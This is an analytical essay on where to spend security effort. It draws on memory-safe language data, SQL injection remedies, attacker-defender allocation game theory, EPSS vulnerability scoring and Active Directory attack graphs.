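The decay figures are limited because they describe only flaws that somebody has found. No such count would have included the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw before Anthropic's model discovered it. If AI models make old code easy to search, that code may turn out to contain more usable flaws than these estimates suggest.

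The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, a fall of 84 percent. Combined with the shares, these numbers imply that all other flaws rose from roughly 70 to roughly 110 a year. Android was much better off overall, but changing languages did not stop other kinds of flaw from increasing. Some of the improvement may also come from Google's parallel work to make its older code safer.

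In 2025, the latest year with figures, the share fell below 20 percent for the first time. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimated that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw, fixed before release, in about 5 million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to search it. But if it contained ten more flaws that no one had found, its density would be 2.2 per million lines, and the density in C and C++ would still be over 400 times as high.

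That single flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4 percent of the code where programmers may use operations that the language cannot check. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had surrounded the data with inaccessible memory, so an attacker could not have exploited the error. Vander Stoep therefore treats safe languages as one part of a layered defence.

Databases have had a similar remedy for longer. Many applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If an online shop pastes a customer's search term into a command, an attacker can type text that the database treats as part of the command, and may be able to read or delete the shop's records. A parameterised query prevents this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command with a blank in it and supplying the search term separately. The database parses the command before filling in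 the blank, so it treats whatever the term contains as data. Language models have no equivalent because they don't enforce a separation between commands and data.

*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems*, by the US agencies CISA and the FBI (2024), favors this method over filtering dangerous input, which it calls brittle and hard to enforce on a large scale. The agencies published their advice after attackers used SQL injection against the file-transfer product. The database program MySQL had offered a suitable remedy since 2004.

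SQL injection persists even though its remedy is twenty years old, which shows that making a fix available is not enough. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains why careful programmers still make the mistake. A function that runs any SQL text is safe only if the text is safe. If a second function passes it unchecked text, that function is dangerous too, and so is everything that calls it. Soon nobody can tell whether a given line is safe without understanding the whole program.

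Kern's solution is to enclose each risky operation in a small module that is safe however other code calls it. Experts review the module, and automatic checks ensure that the rest of the program uses the operation only through it. Kern reports that this nearly eliminated SQL injection at Google, along with a related flaw that lets attackers plant code in web pages. The design resembles Anderson's reference monitor because every use of a dangerous operation passes through a component small enough to review. Broad coverage works here because the engineers concentrated their effort on a few modules that every application shares.

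The evidence on how common SQL injection still is is mixed. David C writes that it is now rare in websites, while MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks it second, up from third the year before. MITRE's list covers all kinds of software, and it also counts how many flaws of each type appear in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. SQL injection has 4 entries in that catalogue, while operating-system command injection, ranked ninth, has 20. SQL injection may therefore still be common in obscure or poorly maintained products, but used by attackers less than its rank suggests.

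### When effort runs thin

The main drawback of broad coverage is that each surface gets less effort. Outside text reaches the office assistant through eight kinds of input, so an engineer who divides a month equally among them has about two and a half working days for each. She could add a filter in that time, but she probably couldn't test it properly against someone determined to get past it.

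Large companies have the same problem. Google found that fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of odd input to make it fail, required constant pressure on each team to run the tests and fix the flaws they exposed. Teams fuzzed too little of the code as a result, and flaws still turned up in code they had fuzzed extensively.

Supporters of broad coverage reply that baseline measures cost little to extend to each additional surface. A company can set one policy requiring multifactor authentication, or provide one database library for all its programmers, and each new account or application then gets the protection. Some measures may even save money. Vander Stoep found that changes written in Rust spent about 25 percent less time in review than similar-sized changes in C++, and that engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have chosen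 Rust for projects that suited it, but the figures still make it unlikely that the safer language slowed them down much.

This reply is convincing for new systems whose owners control their development, but much weaker for organisations that buy their software. A hospital cannot change the language its records system uses, and CISA and the FBI can only suggest that customers ask each supplier whether it has reviewed its code.

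It also fails for flaws that require a separate decision in each case. A database library can guarantee that a customer's text never becomes a command, but it cannot determine whether that customer should see a particular invoice. Missing authorisation checks, which are this kind of flaw, rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's 2025 list. Excessive permissions also need individual review, because someone has to know what an application is for before removing any of its permissions. An automatic tool could have flagged Microsoft's test application as powerful, but a person would still have had to decide whether it needed that power.

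The most serious gap is old systems, which a baseline for new ones leaves unchanged. Microsoft's test tenant was one such system. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes another case, a critical memory error that Google fixed in Android's November 2026 update. An attacker might be able to exploit it without the phone's owner touching anything. The error was in C++ code that generates preview images. The file dates from 2017, but it is unclear when the error was introduced. Cybernews found no sign that attackers had used it, but 43.6 percent of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix, and writing safer new code does not protect them.

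Replacing old code is sometimes impractical, even for Google. A phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of mostly proprietary software built up over decades. Google's researchers had catalogued more than two dozen flaws, 18 of them severe, in the type of modem that Pixel phones use, but Jacobs judges a complete rewrite unrealistic in the near term. For the Pixel 10, Google replaced only the code that reads replies from the internet's address-lookup system. Google chose that code because it handles untrusted data and was separate enough to replace. This meant ranking the modem's components, much as someone who favors protecting only a few of them would.

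## What attacker-defender models say about allocation

Choosing which piece of a modem to rewrite is a decision about where limited work will help most. Economists and operations researchers study such decisions as games in which a defender divides a fixed budget among several targets and an attacker then picks one to attack. Much of this research is about terrorism, where governments divide money among cities, ports and bridges. The mathematics also applies to servers and accounts, although some of the assumptions fit them badly.

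### Dividing a budget among separate targets

Suppose each target has a value *v*, which is the loss if an attack on it succeeds, and a coverage *c*, which is the chance that its defences stop an attack. The expected loss from an attack on that target is then *v*(1 − *c*). The attacker can see every target's coverage and attacks where the expected loss is highest. The defender anticipates this and allocates coverage to make the highest expected loss as low as possible. The defender's budget is the total coverage available, so a budget of 1 could fully protect one target or half protect two.

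A hypothetical company has a customer database worth 100, a file server worth 40 and a brochure website worth 10. At first the defender should spend only on the database, because the attacker will choose it however well the other two are protected. Once the database's coverage reaches 0.6, attacking it yields only 40 on average, the same as attacking the unprotected file server. From then on the defender has to protect both, keeping the attacker's expected gain from each equal. The defender should spend nothing on the website until the expected gain from each of the other two has fallen to 10.

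The exact allocation follows from that equality. If *L* is the expected loss that the protected targets share, each of them has coverage 1 − *L*/*v*. Adding up the coverage of *k* protected targets and setting the total equal to the budget *B* gives

*L* = (*k* − *B*) / Σ(1/*v*),

where the sum runs over the protected targets. With a budget of 1, the defender protects two targets and *L* is 1/(0.01 + 0.025), or 28.6. With a budget of 2, the defender protects all three and *L* is 1/(0.01 + 0.025 + 0.1), or 7.4.

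| Budget | Database (100) | File server (40) | Website (10) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 28.6 |
| 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 7.4 |

Neither extreme does well here. If the defender spends the whole budget of 1 on the database, the attacker attacks the file server and the loss is 40. If the defender splits the budget evenly, the attacker attacks the database and the loss is 66.7. Splitting the budget in proportion to value gives a loss of 33.3, which is close to the best possible result, so a defender whose value estimates are roughly correct doesn't need to solve the equation.

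In *Secure and efficient networks*, Stupak (2023) derives the same formula for a game in which the attacker can see the network but not which computers the defender is protecting. Coverage here means the probability that the defender protects a given computer. The defender chooses at random, with probabilities set so that the attacker expects to gain equally from attacking any computer that might be protected.

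The attacker in this version also has to randomise. In the example with a budget of 1, he would attack the file server 71 percent of the time and the database 29 percent, because if he favoured the database, the defender would guard it. A count of past attacks can therefore be a poor guide to which components are most valuable.

Stupak also lets the defender design the network, with each computer's value equal to its number of connections. With ten computers and enough resources to protect one, the expected loss is just under 1 if nine of them connect only to a central hub, and 8.1 if every computer connects to every other. The hub design is the safest because half of the value is in the hub, but it is the least useful because it has the fewest connections. Stupak finds that it is best overall only when connections are expensive. When defences are scarce, the best network often has a fully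 connected core and a sparse periphery.

In the basic version of this game, an attacker who takes the hub gets only the hub's own value. In a real network, an attacker who controls the hub can often reach everything attached to it, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's signing key. The basic result therefore makes hubs look safer than they are. Stupak also offers a variant with larger damage.

### When defenders don't know what attackers want

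The calculation above assumes that the attacker and defender value the targets alike. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) drops this assumption. In its model, the attacker sees how well each location is protected, while the defender can only assign probabilities to what the attacker wants. The defender still sometimes does best by leaving a location undefended.

In an earlier report with the same title, Bier (2005) explained that leaving some targets undefended is more likely to be optimal when the budget is tight and the targets differ widely in value. She thought these conditions applied to American anti-terrorism grants, which guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money regardless of risk. She suggested that much additional protection for the smaller states might not be worthwhile.

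A target can also be too secure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack would cost the defender 100 at one site and 20 at another, but the attacker values them equally. Attacks on the first site succeed half the time, and the defender can't improve that. If attacks on the second succeed only 10 percent of the time, the attacker chooses the first, and the expected loss is 50. If the defender weakens the second site until attacks on it succeed 60 percent of the time, the attacker switches to it and the expected loss falls to 12. Bier and her coauthors show that every target has some level of protection that is too high compared with the others. The practical lesson is probably that money spent on a minor component can do harm by sending attackers to a major one, rather than that defenders should weaken anything deliberately.

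The results are worst for a defender with many similar targets. If a company faces one attack that would cost $100,000 if it succeeded, and fully protecting a server costs $2,000, then protecting every server is worthwhile with 40 servers ($80,000) but not with 60 ($120,000). Protecting only some of them sends the attacker to the rest. Bier concluded that defending large numbers of individual assets is hopeless. The alternatives she saw were to concentrate on the few targets most likely to be attacked or to make attacking less worthwhile in general.

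If one target is more likely to be attacked than any other, and there are enough other targets, the defender should act as though it were the only one that mattered. This can be true even if the defender values that target less than the rest. But if the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, the defender may do best to protect none of them, including the most valuable. Whether to concentrate defenses therefore depends on the attacker's interests as well as the defender's.

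Bier and her coauthors also found that the defender does better to publish the allocation than to hide it. A defender who announces the allocation before the attack can always choose the same protections as one who keeps it secret, and may find others that steer the attacker towards less damaging targets. A company might gain by disclosing that its administrators all log in with physical security keys.

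This result assumes the defender can buy protection in any amount. Bier's counterexample is the air marshal, an armed officer who travels on some flights. An airline can't put a tenth of a marshal on each flight, so it is better to keep secret which flights have one. In the database example, a defender with a single indivisible guard would lose 40 by posting it openly at the database, but only 28.6 by moving it unpredictably between the database and the file server. The defender could announce the probabilities without increasing this loss, as long as nobody knew where the guard was on a given day.

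### Several routes to one asset

In the examples so far, an attack on one target has not affected the others. In many computer systems, though, the components an attacker can reach directly are worth little themselves but lead to something valuable. Suppose that three entry points all lead to one asset worth 100, and that the budget is again 1. The attacker will use the least protected entry point, so the defender does best by giving each a coverage of one third, which leaves an expected loss of 66.7. If the office assistant's eight inputs all led to the same mailbox, an even split would leave an expected loss of 87.5.

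If the defender spends the budget on a gate that every route passes through, and the gate stops 90 percent of attacks, the expected loss falls to 10. The gate beats an even split across three routes if it stops more than a third of attacks, and across eight routes if it stops more than an eighth.

If the attacker finds one unguarded route around the gate, the loss goes back to 100. This is worse than the even split, and strengthening the gate doesn't help. In this illustrative model, the defender should therefore spend first on complete mediation, which means making sure that no route avoids the gate, and only then on improving the gate.

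The result is so stark partly because this attacker sees everything. Suppose instead that the attacker finds the unguarded route with probability *p* and otherwise attacks the gate. The expected loss is then 10 + 90*p*, which stays below 66.7 unless *p* is greater than 63 percent. A gate with an obscure hole can therefore still be better than three mediocre entry defences, at least until someone publishes the hole or a tool makes it easy to find.

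### Hardening each target or covering them all

In research on terrorism, the equivalent of the gate is overarching protection, which covers many targets at once. The usual examples are border security and intelligence work. A government can also harden individual targets, for example by putting barriers around a stadium. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses one case in which protecting a site does nothing for the others, and another in which the defender can also pay for border defence or intelligence that protects every site if it succeeds.

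Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, observed that officials find it fairly easy to decide which targets to harden, but much harder to compare hardening with a different kind of defense, such as stopping weapons at the border. They built a model to make this comparison and applied it to critical assets in Wisconsin. In some cases, its allocation was substantially better than how officials had historically divided the budget. An allocation will look good by the standards of the model that produced it, so this is better evidence that past budgets were inconsistent than that the model's allocation was right.

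In a simplified model with *n* equally valuable targets, the choice between hardening each target and buying overarching protection depends on *n* and on how effective each kind of spending is. Spending *x* on hardening one target cuts an attack's chance of getting past that target's own defences to e^(−*ax*), and spending *y* on overarching protection cuts its chance of getting past the shared layer to e^(−*by*), where *a* and *b* measure how much protection each kind of spending buys. An attack has to get past both layers, so the two chances multiply. Money for hardening has to be divided among the *n* targets, but overarching protection covers all of them, so it is the better buy once *n* is greater than *a*/*b*. For example, if hardening is ten times as effective for the single target it protects, overarching protection is still the better buy when there are more than ten targets.

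Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier, in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections*, studied a more realistic version with diminishing returns, where the best allocation is usually a mixture. Their defender can harden single assets, protect groups of assets within a city, or protect groups of cities. The attacker chooses the asset with the highest expected damage. Their starting numbers strongly favoured hardening: the first small amount spent on hardening an asset protected it 100 times as effectively as the same amount spent on a country-level measure. Even so, as the number of assets per city grew, the best allocation moved money from hardening to the overarching protections.

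As more cities were added, country-level spending rose, but spending on hardening first rose and then fell. When Yolmeh and colleagues made city-level protection about a third more cost-effective, both hardening and city-level spending changed pattern. They concluded that accurate estimates of cost-effectiveness are important, and noted that these estimates are often uncertain. Few security teams could estimate to within a third how much protection a dollar buys, so the general direction of these results is more useful to them than any particular budget split.

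One of their examples shows that equal risk can require very unequal spending. One city has ten assets worth between 5 and 10 each, and another has a single asset worth 5. With no overarching protection available and a budget of 100, the best allocation gives the first city 96.84 and the second 3.16. The expected damage from an attack is then 1.94 in either city. As in the database example, the defender equalises the remaining losses on the protected targets.

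Supporters of broad coverage favour, among other measures, a company-wide rule on multifactor authentication and a shared database library, and both count as overarching protection. Each also concentrates the work in one place, so the models give both sides a reason to look for such measures before arguing about the remaining budget.

However, the models mostly assume that attackers can't bypass the overarching layer. Yolmeh and colleagues require the attacker to breach every protection that covers an asset. Levitin and Hausken (2012), in *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks*, likewise assume that the attacker must penetrate the overarching protection before destroying anything. This property, called complete mediation, is often in doubt in real systems. The models can show how much to spend on a layer that has it, but not whether a particular layer does.

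Levitin and Hausken compare two arrangements of the elements behind the shared layer. The attacker has to destroy every element to destroy a parallel system, but only one to destroy a series system. Suppose three elements each have an independent 50 percent chance of surviving an attack. An attacker who is past the shared layer and attacks all three destroys the parallel system 12.5 percent of the time and the series system 87.5 percent.

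The same components can be parallel for one kind of harm and series for another. If a company keeps three copies of its customer records, an attacker has to reach all three to destroy the records but only one to steal them. Adding a fourth copy makes destruction harder and theft easier. A defender therefore has to decide which harm matters more before choosing whether to spread protection across the copies or keep fewer of them.

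Spending also depends on the order in which layers are attacked. *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets* (Hausken, 2014) compares a game in which the two sides contest a shared layer and each asset's own protection at the same time with one in which the attacker must win the shared layer first. In the sequential game, if the two sides have equal costs and value the assets equally, the defender spends more on the shared layer than the attacker does, to avoid having to fight over each asset. If the attacker wins that layer anyway, both sides fight harder over the individual assets than in the simultaneous game. Under what Hausken considers reasonable assumptions, the defender prefers two layers and the attacker prefers one, so individual protection is still useful behind a strong shared layer.

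### Weakest links, and waiting to find them

Several teams or companies often share responsibility for one system, and its reliability then depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts in the total-effort case, on the lowest effort in the weakest-link case, and on the highest effort in the best-shot case.

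Suppose three teams spend nine days, five days and one day a month on security, and the company can pay for one more day. If each team runs its own login page to the same customer records, the attacker will use the least secure page, so the extra day should go to the team that spends one day (a weakest-link case). If the teams' filters sit one behind another on a single route, and the strictest filter determines what gets through, the day should go to the team that spends nine (a best-shot case). If the teams are all searching the same program for bugs and finding different ones, total effort matters, and the day can go to any of them. People who disagree about whether to spread effort or concentrate it may have different systems in mind.

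Varian's main concern was free riding, or relying on others' efforts instead of making one's own. In a best-shot case, the weaker teams have no reason to work, while in a weakest-link case, no team gains by doing more than the team that does the least. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) uses similar games to study why internet users vary so much in how much they invest in security, even though most know it matters and can easily get the tools.

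Separate defenders can also spend too much. In Bier's account, a defender that protects itself may push the attacker towards a neighbour, who then adds more protection of its own. In the resulting race, both spend more than a single owner of both targets would. She suggested that when the US Postal Service made its mail more secure, some of the risk may have moved to private carriers. Separate defenders tend to spend too little when one defender's work also protects the others, as it does when it stops a virus from spreading, and too much when it sends attackers to them. In both cases, a company has a reason to let someone responsible for the whole system decide where the money goes.

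The weakest link also changes when a defender fixes it. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how card fraud shifted after British banks began verifying payments with a PIN instead of a signature. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals soon switched to using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and to purchases made without presenting the card, and losses from those purchases rose much more than the banks had forecast. Many banks later introduced PIN readers for online transactions.

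Böhme and Moore model the allocation of defensive effort as a game with many rounds. The defender faces 25 possible kinds of attack and can block each by paying for a particular defence. The defender can only estimate what each attack costs to carry out, but the attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack left open, provided it is profitable. An asset worth $1 million earns 5 percent, and each successful attack causes a loss of $25,000.

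They compare a defender who has to buy all defences at the start with one who can add more after seeing which attacks occur.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Low (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
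| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can buy defences only once buys an extra one as insurance when there is a little uncertainty, but buys none when there is a lot, because any purchase would probably block the wrong attack. A defender who can react starts with fewer defences and waits for attacks to reveal the weak points. At low uncertainty, this means accepting more attacks, but it raises the return on security spending from 31.2 to 52.8 percent because the defender wastes less money guarding against attacks that would never have happened.

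Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches may be side effects of a sensible policy of waiting for attacks before paying for defenses, rather than signs of negligence. The argument is good for losses of the size they assumed, but a successful attack in their model costs only 2.5 percent of the asset's value. If it cost the whole $1 million, a defender who kept to the same policy at high uncertainty would lose an average of $157,000 per round on an asset that earns $50,000. Some losses also can't be reversed. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment and block the next one, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. A defender might reasonably wait when losses are small and repairable, while paying in advance to prevent irreversible ones.

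The model also assumes that the defender notices each attack and learns how it worked. A company without good logs would suffer the losses without learning where the weak link was. Böhme and Moore note that they count only the defender's private costs, so a policy that is rational for a company could still be bad for its customers. They also found that when uncertainty is moderate, large upfront costs make it worthwhile to buy more defences early.

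A defender can pay to reduce the uncertainty. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated model to security work done before software is released. In this model, that work helps the defender learn about flaws and raises the attacker's costs. Code review and testing are therefore worth more than the value of removing bugs, because they also help the defender decide where to spend next.

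### How well the assumptions fit computer systems

Attackers can see some defences but not others. Stupak mentions port scans, which show what services a machine offers to the network, and Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, as ways to look. An outsider usually can't see whether anyone reads a company's logs. Defences that attackers can't see don't steer them to other targets. If an attacker saw no defences and picked a target at random, the defender should protect the most valuable target completely before spending anything on the next.

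Spending the whole budget on the database is also best if the attacker strikes every target at once, which automated tools make easy. The total expected loss in the database example is then the sum over all three targets. With a budget of 1, that loss is 50 if everything is spent on the database, 67.1 under the allocation that was best against a single attack, and 100 under an even split. As long as each unit of coverage costs the same everywhere, an attack on every target strengthens the case for concentrating the defense.

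If an attacker makes ten independent attempts at a gate that stops 90 percent of them, the expected loss on the asset behind it rises from 10 to 65. A hard barrier holds up much better, because repeating a failed attempt doesn't create the flaw the attacker needs.

Coverage also depends on how hard the attacker tries. A later paper, also titled *Choosing what to protect*, criticises Bier and her coauthors for leaving out the attacker's effort. In its model, an attack's chance of success depends on both sides' effort. This is more realistic for software, where a defence that stops nearly every amateur may barely slow down a state agency. A defender using these models should therefore decide which attackers to plan for before estimating coverage.

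Most of the models also assume that the defender can buy protection in any amount, and that each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Some security measures don't fit this assumption because they do little until they are complete. Half of a correctness proof gives far less than half the assurance, and a company that replaces only some of its unsafe login pages may still be attacked through the rest. Spreading a budget across measures like these can buy several defences that don't work. Other measures do fit the assumption, because basic precautions are cheap and further improvements are expensive.

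Precautions that use little of the budget don't necessarily change which targets get protection. Suppose that in the database example, the first 0.5 of coverage on any target uses only 0.1 of the budget, and the remaining 0.5 uses 0.9. A budget of 1 now reduces the expected loss to 15.9 instead of 28.6, but the best allocation still gives the website nothing, because an attacker would gain only 10 from it.

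That conclusion depends on the website being worth only 10. If its server stores a password for the database, the website is worth 100 to an attacker, as was the case with the forgotten test application at Microsoft. The defender who left it unprotected then loses 100, which is worse than the 66.7 lost by splitting the budget evenly across all the targets. A defender who knew the website's true value could have split the budget equally between the website and the database and lost only 50.

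The possibility of such a mistake doesn't always justify covering everything. In this example, moving a little of the budget to the website reduces the expected loss only if the chance that the website is really worth 100 is greater than about 22 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the defender should leave the website unprotected, but finding out its true value in advance would still reduce the expected loss by 5, as much as increasing the budget by about 19 percent would. Checking what each component can reach may therefore be worthwhile even when protecting all of them is not.

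## Can defenders tell which components matter?

A company that wants to concentrate its effort has to rank the flaws in its software. It also has to rank its machines and accounts by the harm an attacker could do from each. Far more data exists on flaws, partly because they are public while company networks are private.

### How few flaws attackers use

Most published software flaws get a CVE number, an identifier on a public list. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) counted 1,766 KEV entries on 3 November 2026, or 0.4 percent of the 418,263 CVE records. Other catalogues and individual reports of attacks bring the number of flaws known to have been used to 3,690, or 0.9 percent.

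Research behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a much higher figure. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, a company that helps develop the system, reported evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, equal to roughly 5 percent of the approximately 239,000 flaws that had severity scores at the time.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each source counts. The EPSS data includes malware activity and automatic detections, so it may contain many attempts that failed. CISA lists what it has observed and chosen to publish, with US federal agencies in mind. Commercial catalogues fall in between. For the first half of 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported 495 newly exploited flaws in the catalogue of VulnCheck, Garrity's employer. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 for its own catalogue and 82 for CISA's.

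By any of these counts, more than nine in ten published flaws have no record of use by attackers. With a perfect ranking, a company could therefore skip most of its repair work.

### Predicting which flaws those will be

Many companies rank flaws by their CVSS severity score, which runs from 0 to 10. It describes how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not how likely anyone is to try. EPSS estimates every day the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will use each flaw somewhere in the world within 30 days.

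A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 1,400 signals, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of them: the flaw's age, the product's vendor, words in the description, severity ratings, mentions online, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. Its developers set the weights by fitting the model to records of past attacks.

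Scores can change quickly. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after a month. CISA added it to the catalogue in March.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) judged rankings by two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws repaired / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws repaired / all flaws repaired

A company that repairs every flaw has perfect coverage but very low efficiency. To compare the scores, suppose a company has 1,000 unrepaired flaws, in the same mix as flaws worldwide, and attackers will use 38 of them in the next month. The first two rows below apply the developers' 2025 percentages to this company. The third uses a benchmark that Empirical Security ran from January to May 2026.

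| Rule | Repairs | Exploited flaws caught | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with severity 7 or more | 507 | 28 | 74% | 6% |
| Highest EPSS scores | 60 | 28 | 74% | 47% |
| Sixty flaws with severity 9 or more | 60 | 6 | 16% | 10% |

With time for 60 repairs, the company would catch about 28 exploited flaws using EPSS and about 6 using severity.

These percentages come from people who build the system and sell services around it, and an outside test only partly supports them. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) took 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. Forty of these flaws entered CISA's catalogue in the next 180 days. The top 5 percent by EPSS (1,919 flaws) included 16 of the 40, and the top 5 percent by severity included 5, while a random 5 percent would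 have included about 2. Twenty-one of the 40 were in neither score's top 5 percent.

Ranking by severity did badly partly because so many flaws share the same score. Flaws tied at 9.8 took 1,678 of its 1,919 places, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. With any other tie-break, it would still have caught at most 9. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, severity caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but a different tie-break could have reversed the order. Eleven cases are too few to show that EPSS has lost its advantage.

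EPSS had an efficiency of 0.83 percent in the 2025 test, against 47 percent in its developers' figures. Most of that difference comes from the test's stricter definition of an exploited flaw. With only 40 such flaws to find, even a list of 1,919 that included them all would have had an efficiency of 2.1 percent. Coverage was also lower, at 40 percent instead of 74, probably in part because Martinuz and Ceravolo removed every flaw already in CISA's catalogue, which left the harder cases. Empirical Security knows of about 19,000 flaws that attackers have ever used and sees attacks on about 12,000 in a month, so most of those must recur from month to month. Predicting next month's attacks therefore largely means recognising flaws already under attack.

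So EPSS should help more with a long backlog of old flaws than with flaws announced this week. The developers have since released a new version, in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a test of ranking accuracy, up from 0.514 for the previous version. A perfect model would score 1. Nobody has yet repeated the outside test on the new version.

Improving EPSS won't show a company which of its components matter, because a flaw gets the same score on a lobby display screen as on the server that controls every employee's account.

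### Mapping the routes

An attack graph maps how an attacker could move through a network. Its nodes are accounts, machines and groups of users with shared permissions, and its edges are steps an attacker could take from one to another. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the use of such graphs for Active Directory, the Windows account database, to work by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon in 2009. They described an "identity snowball attack", in which each compromised machine gives the attacker logins that work on others. The tool BloodHound now draws these graphs automatically, for both attackers and defenders.

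Here is an invented company modeled as a graph with seven nodes and eight edges. The attacker can start from either laptop or the web server and wants the directory.

- receptionist's laptop → help-desk account (its credentials are still in memory)
- sales laptop → help-desk account (same reason)
- sales laptop → file server (the salesperson can administer it)
- web server → file server (they share an administrator password)
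- help-desk account → file server (it has administrator rights there)
- help-desk account → backup account (it can reset the password)
- file server → backup account (which logs on there every night)
- backup account → directory (it can restore the directory from an altered copy)

These edges make six routes to the directory. A minimum cut is the smallest set of edges, or of nodes, whose removal severs every route. Here it is the last edge alone, since all six routes use it. By a theorem in graph theory, the number of edges in the minimum cut always equals the largest number of routes no two of which share an edge.

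Counting routes can mislead defenders. Removing the help-desk account cuts four of the six routes, but an attacker who starts from the sales laptop or the web server, two of the three starting points, can still reach the directory through the file server as easily as before.

The smallest cut may not take the least work either. Suppose removing the last edge means building a separate backup system for the directory, which takes 20 days. Stopping the help desk from resetting the backup password takes 2 days, and moving the nightly backup off the file server takes 3. Those two changes remove two edges instead of one, but they also sever every route and take only 5 days in total.

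Suppose someone once saved a directory administrator's password in a script on the web server. This adds a ninth edge, straight from the web server to the directory, that is not on the map. The company spends its five days and the map shows no routes left, but the attacker still reaches the directory through the web server. The true minimum cut has at least two edges, because the new route shares none with the old ones. Administrators usually build these maps from the directory's records of accounts and permissions, which would not include a password in a script.

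Research on these graphs has mostly been about which edges to block when the budget is too small to block them all. According to *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), the 2009 work aimed to block a small number of edges so that most starting points lose their routes. The 2021 paper looks for the best possible choice of edges instead of using a rule of thumb, which is hard to compute for graphs in general. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) makes the computation manageable by exploiting structures typical of these directories.

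In the 2022 model, each edge has a chance of failing when the attacker tries it, and blocking an edge makes failure certain. As in the allocation games, the attacker sees the defences and takes the best remaining route, so the defender gains little from closing one route if the next is nearly as good.

These algorithms find a good cut in any graph, but even a good cut may be large. One company may have a single backup account that every route passes through, while another has hundreds of separate routes. A company therefore has to examine its own directory before assuming that a few nodes account for most of the risk.

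### Attacks nobody records

Both kinds of ranking depend on what people have noticed. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on those machines using 61 of the flaws it listed as newly exploited. According to Garrity, only 12 of those 61 are in CISA's catalogue, so a company that fixed only the flaws CISA lists would have left the other 49 open.

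The gaps are probably not random. Routers and remote-access devices usually can't run the software that detects intruders on laptops, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of incidents that Google's Mandiant unit investigated (Kutscher, 2026). Intruders using one piece of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90. Suppose attackers use 100 flaws in laptops and 100 in routers, and defenders notice 80 percent of the laptop flaws and 20 percent of the router flaws. Laptops will then look four times as dangerous as routers in the records. A model trained on those records will repeat the mistake, and testing it against the same records will not reveal it.

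A change at the US government's main vulnerability database could add to the problem. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, since April 2026 the database's staff have given priority to analysing flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software that federal agencies use and in other critical software. Other flaws have no scheduled date for analysis. A flaw that attackers are exploiting unnoticed may therefore lack a detailed description, which leaves a scoring model with less data. EPSS uses other sources as a backup, so the effect may be small.

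Attackers can also change their methods once defenders act on a ranking. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6 percent of intrusions in 2025 as automatic filters improved, while phishing by telephone rose to 11 percent. These are shares of the cases one company investigated, so they don't prove that the same criminals switched from email to telephone. Such a switch would resemble what British card fraudsters did after banks introduced PINs.

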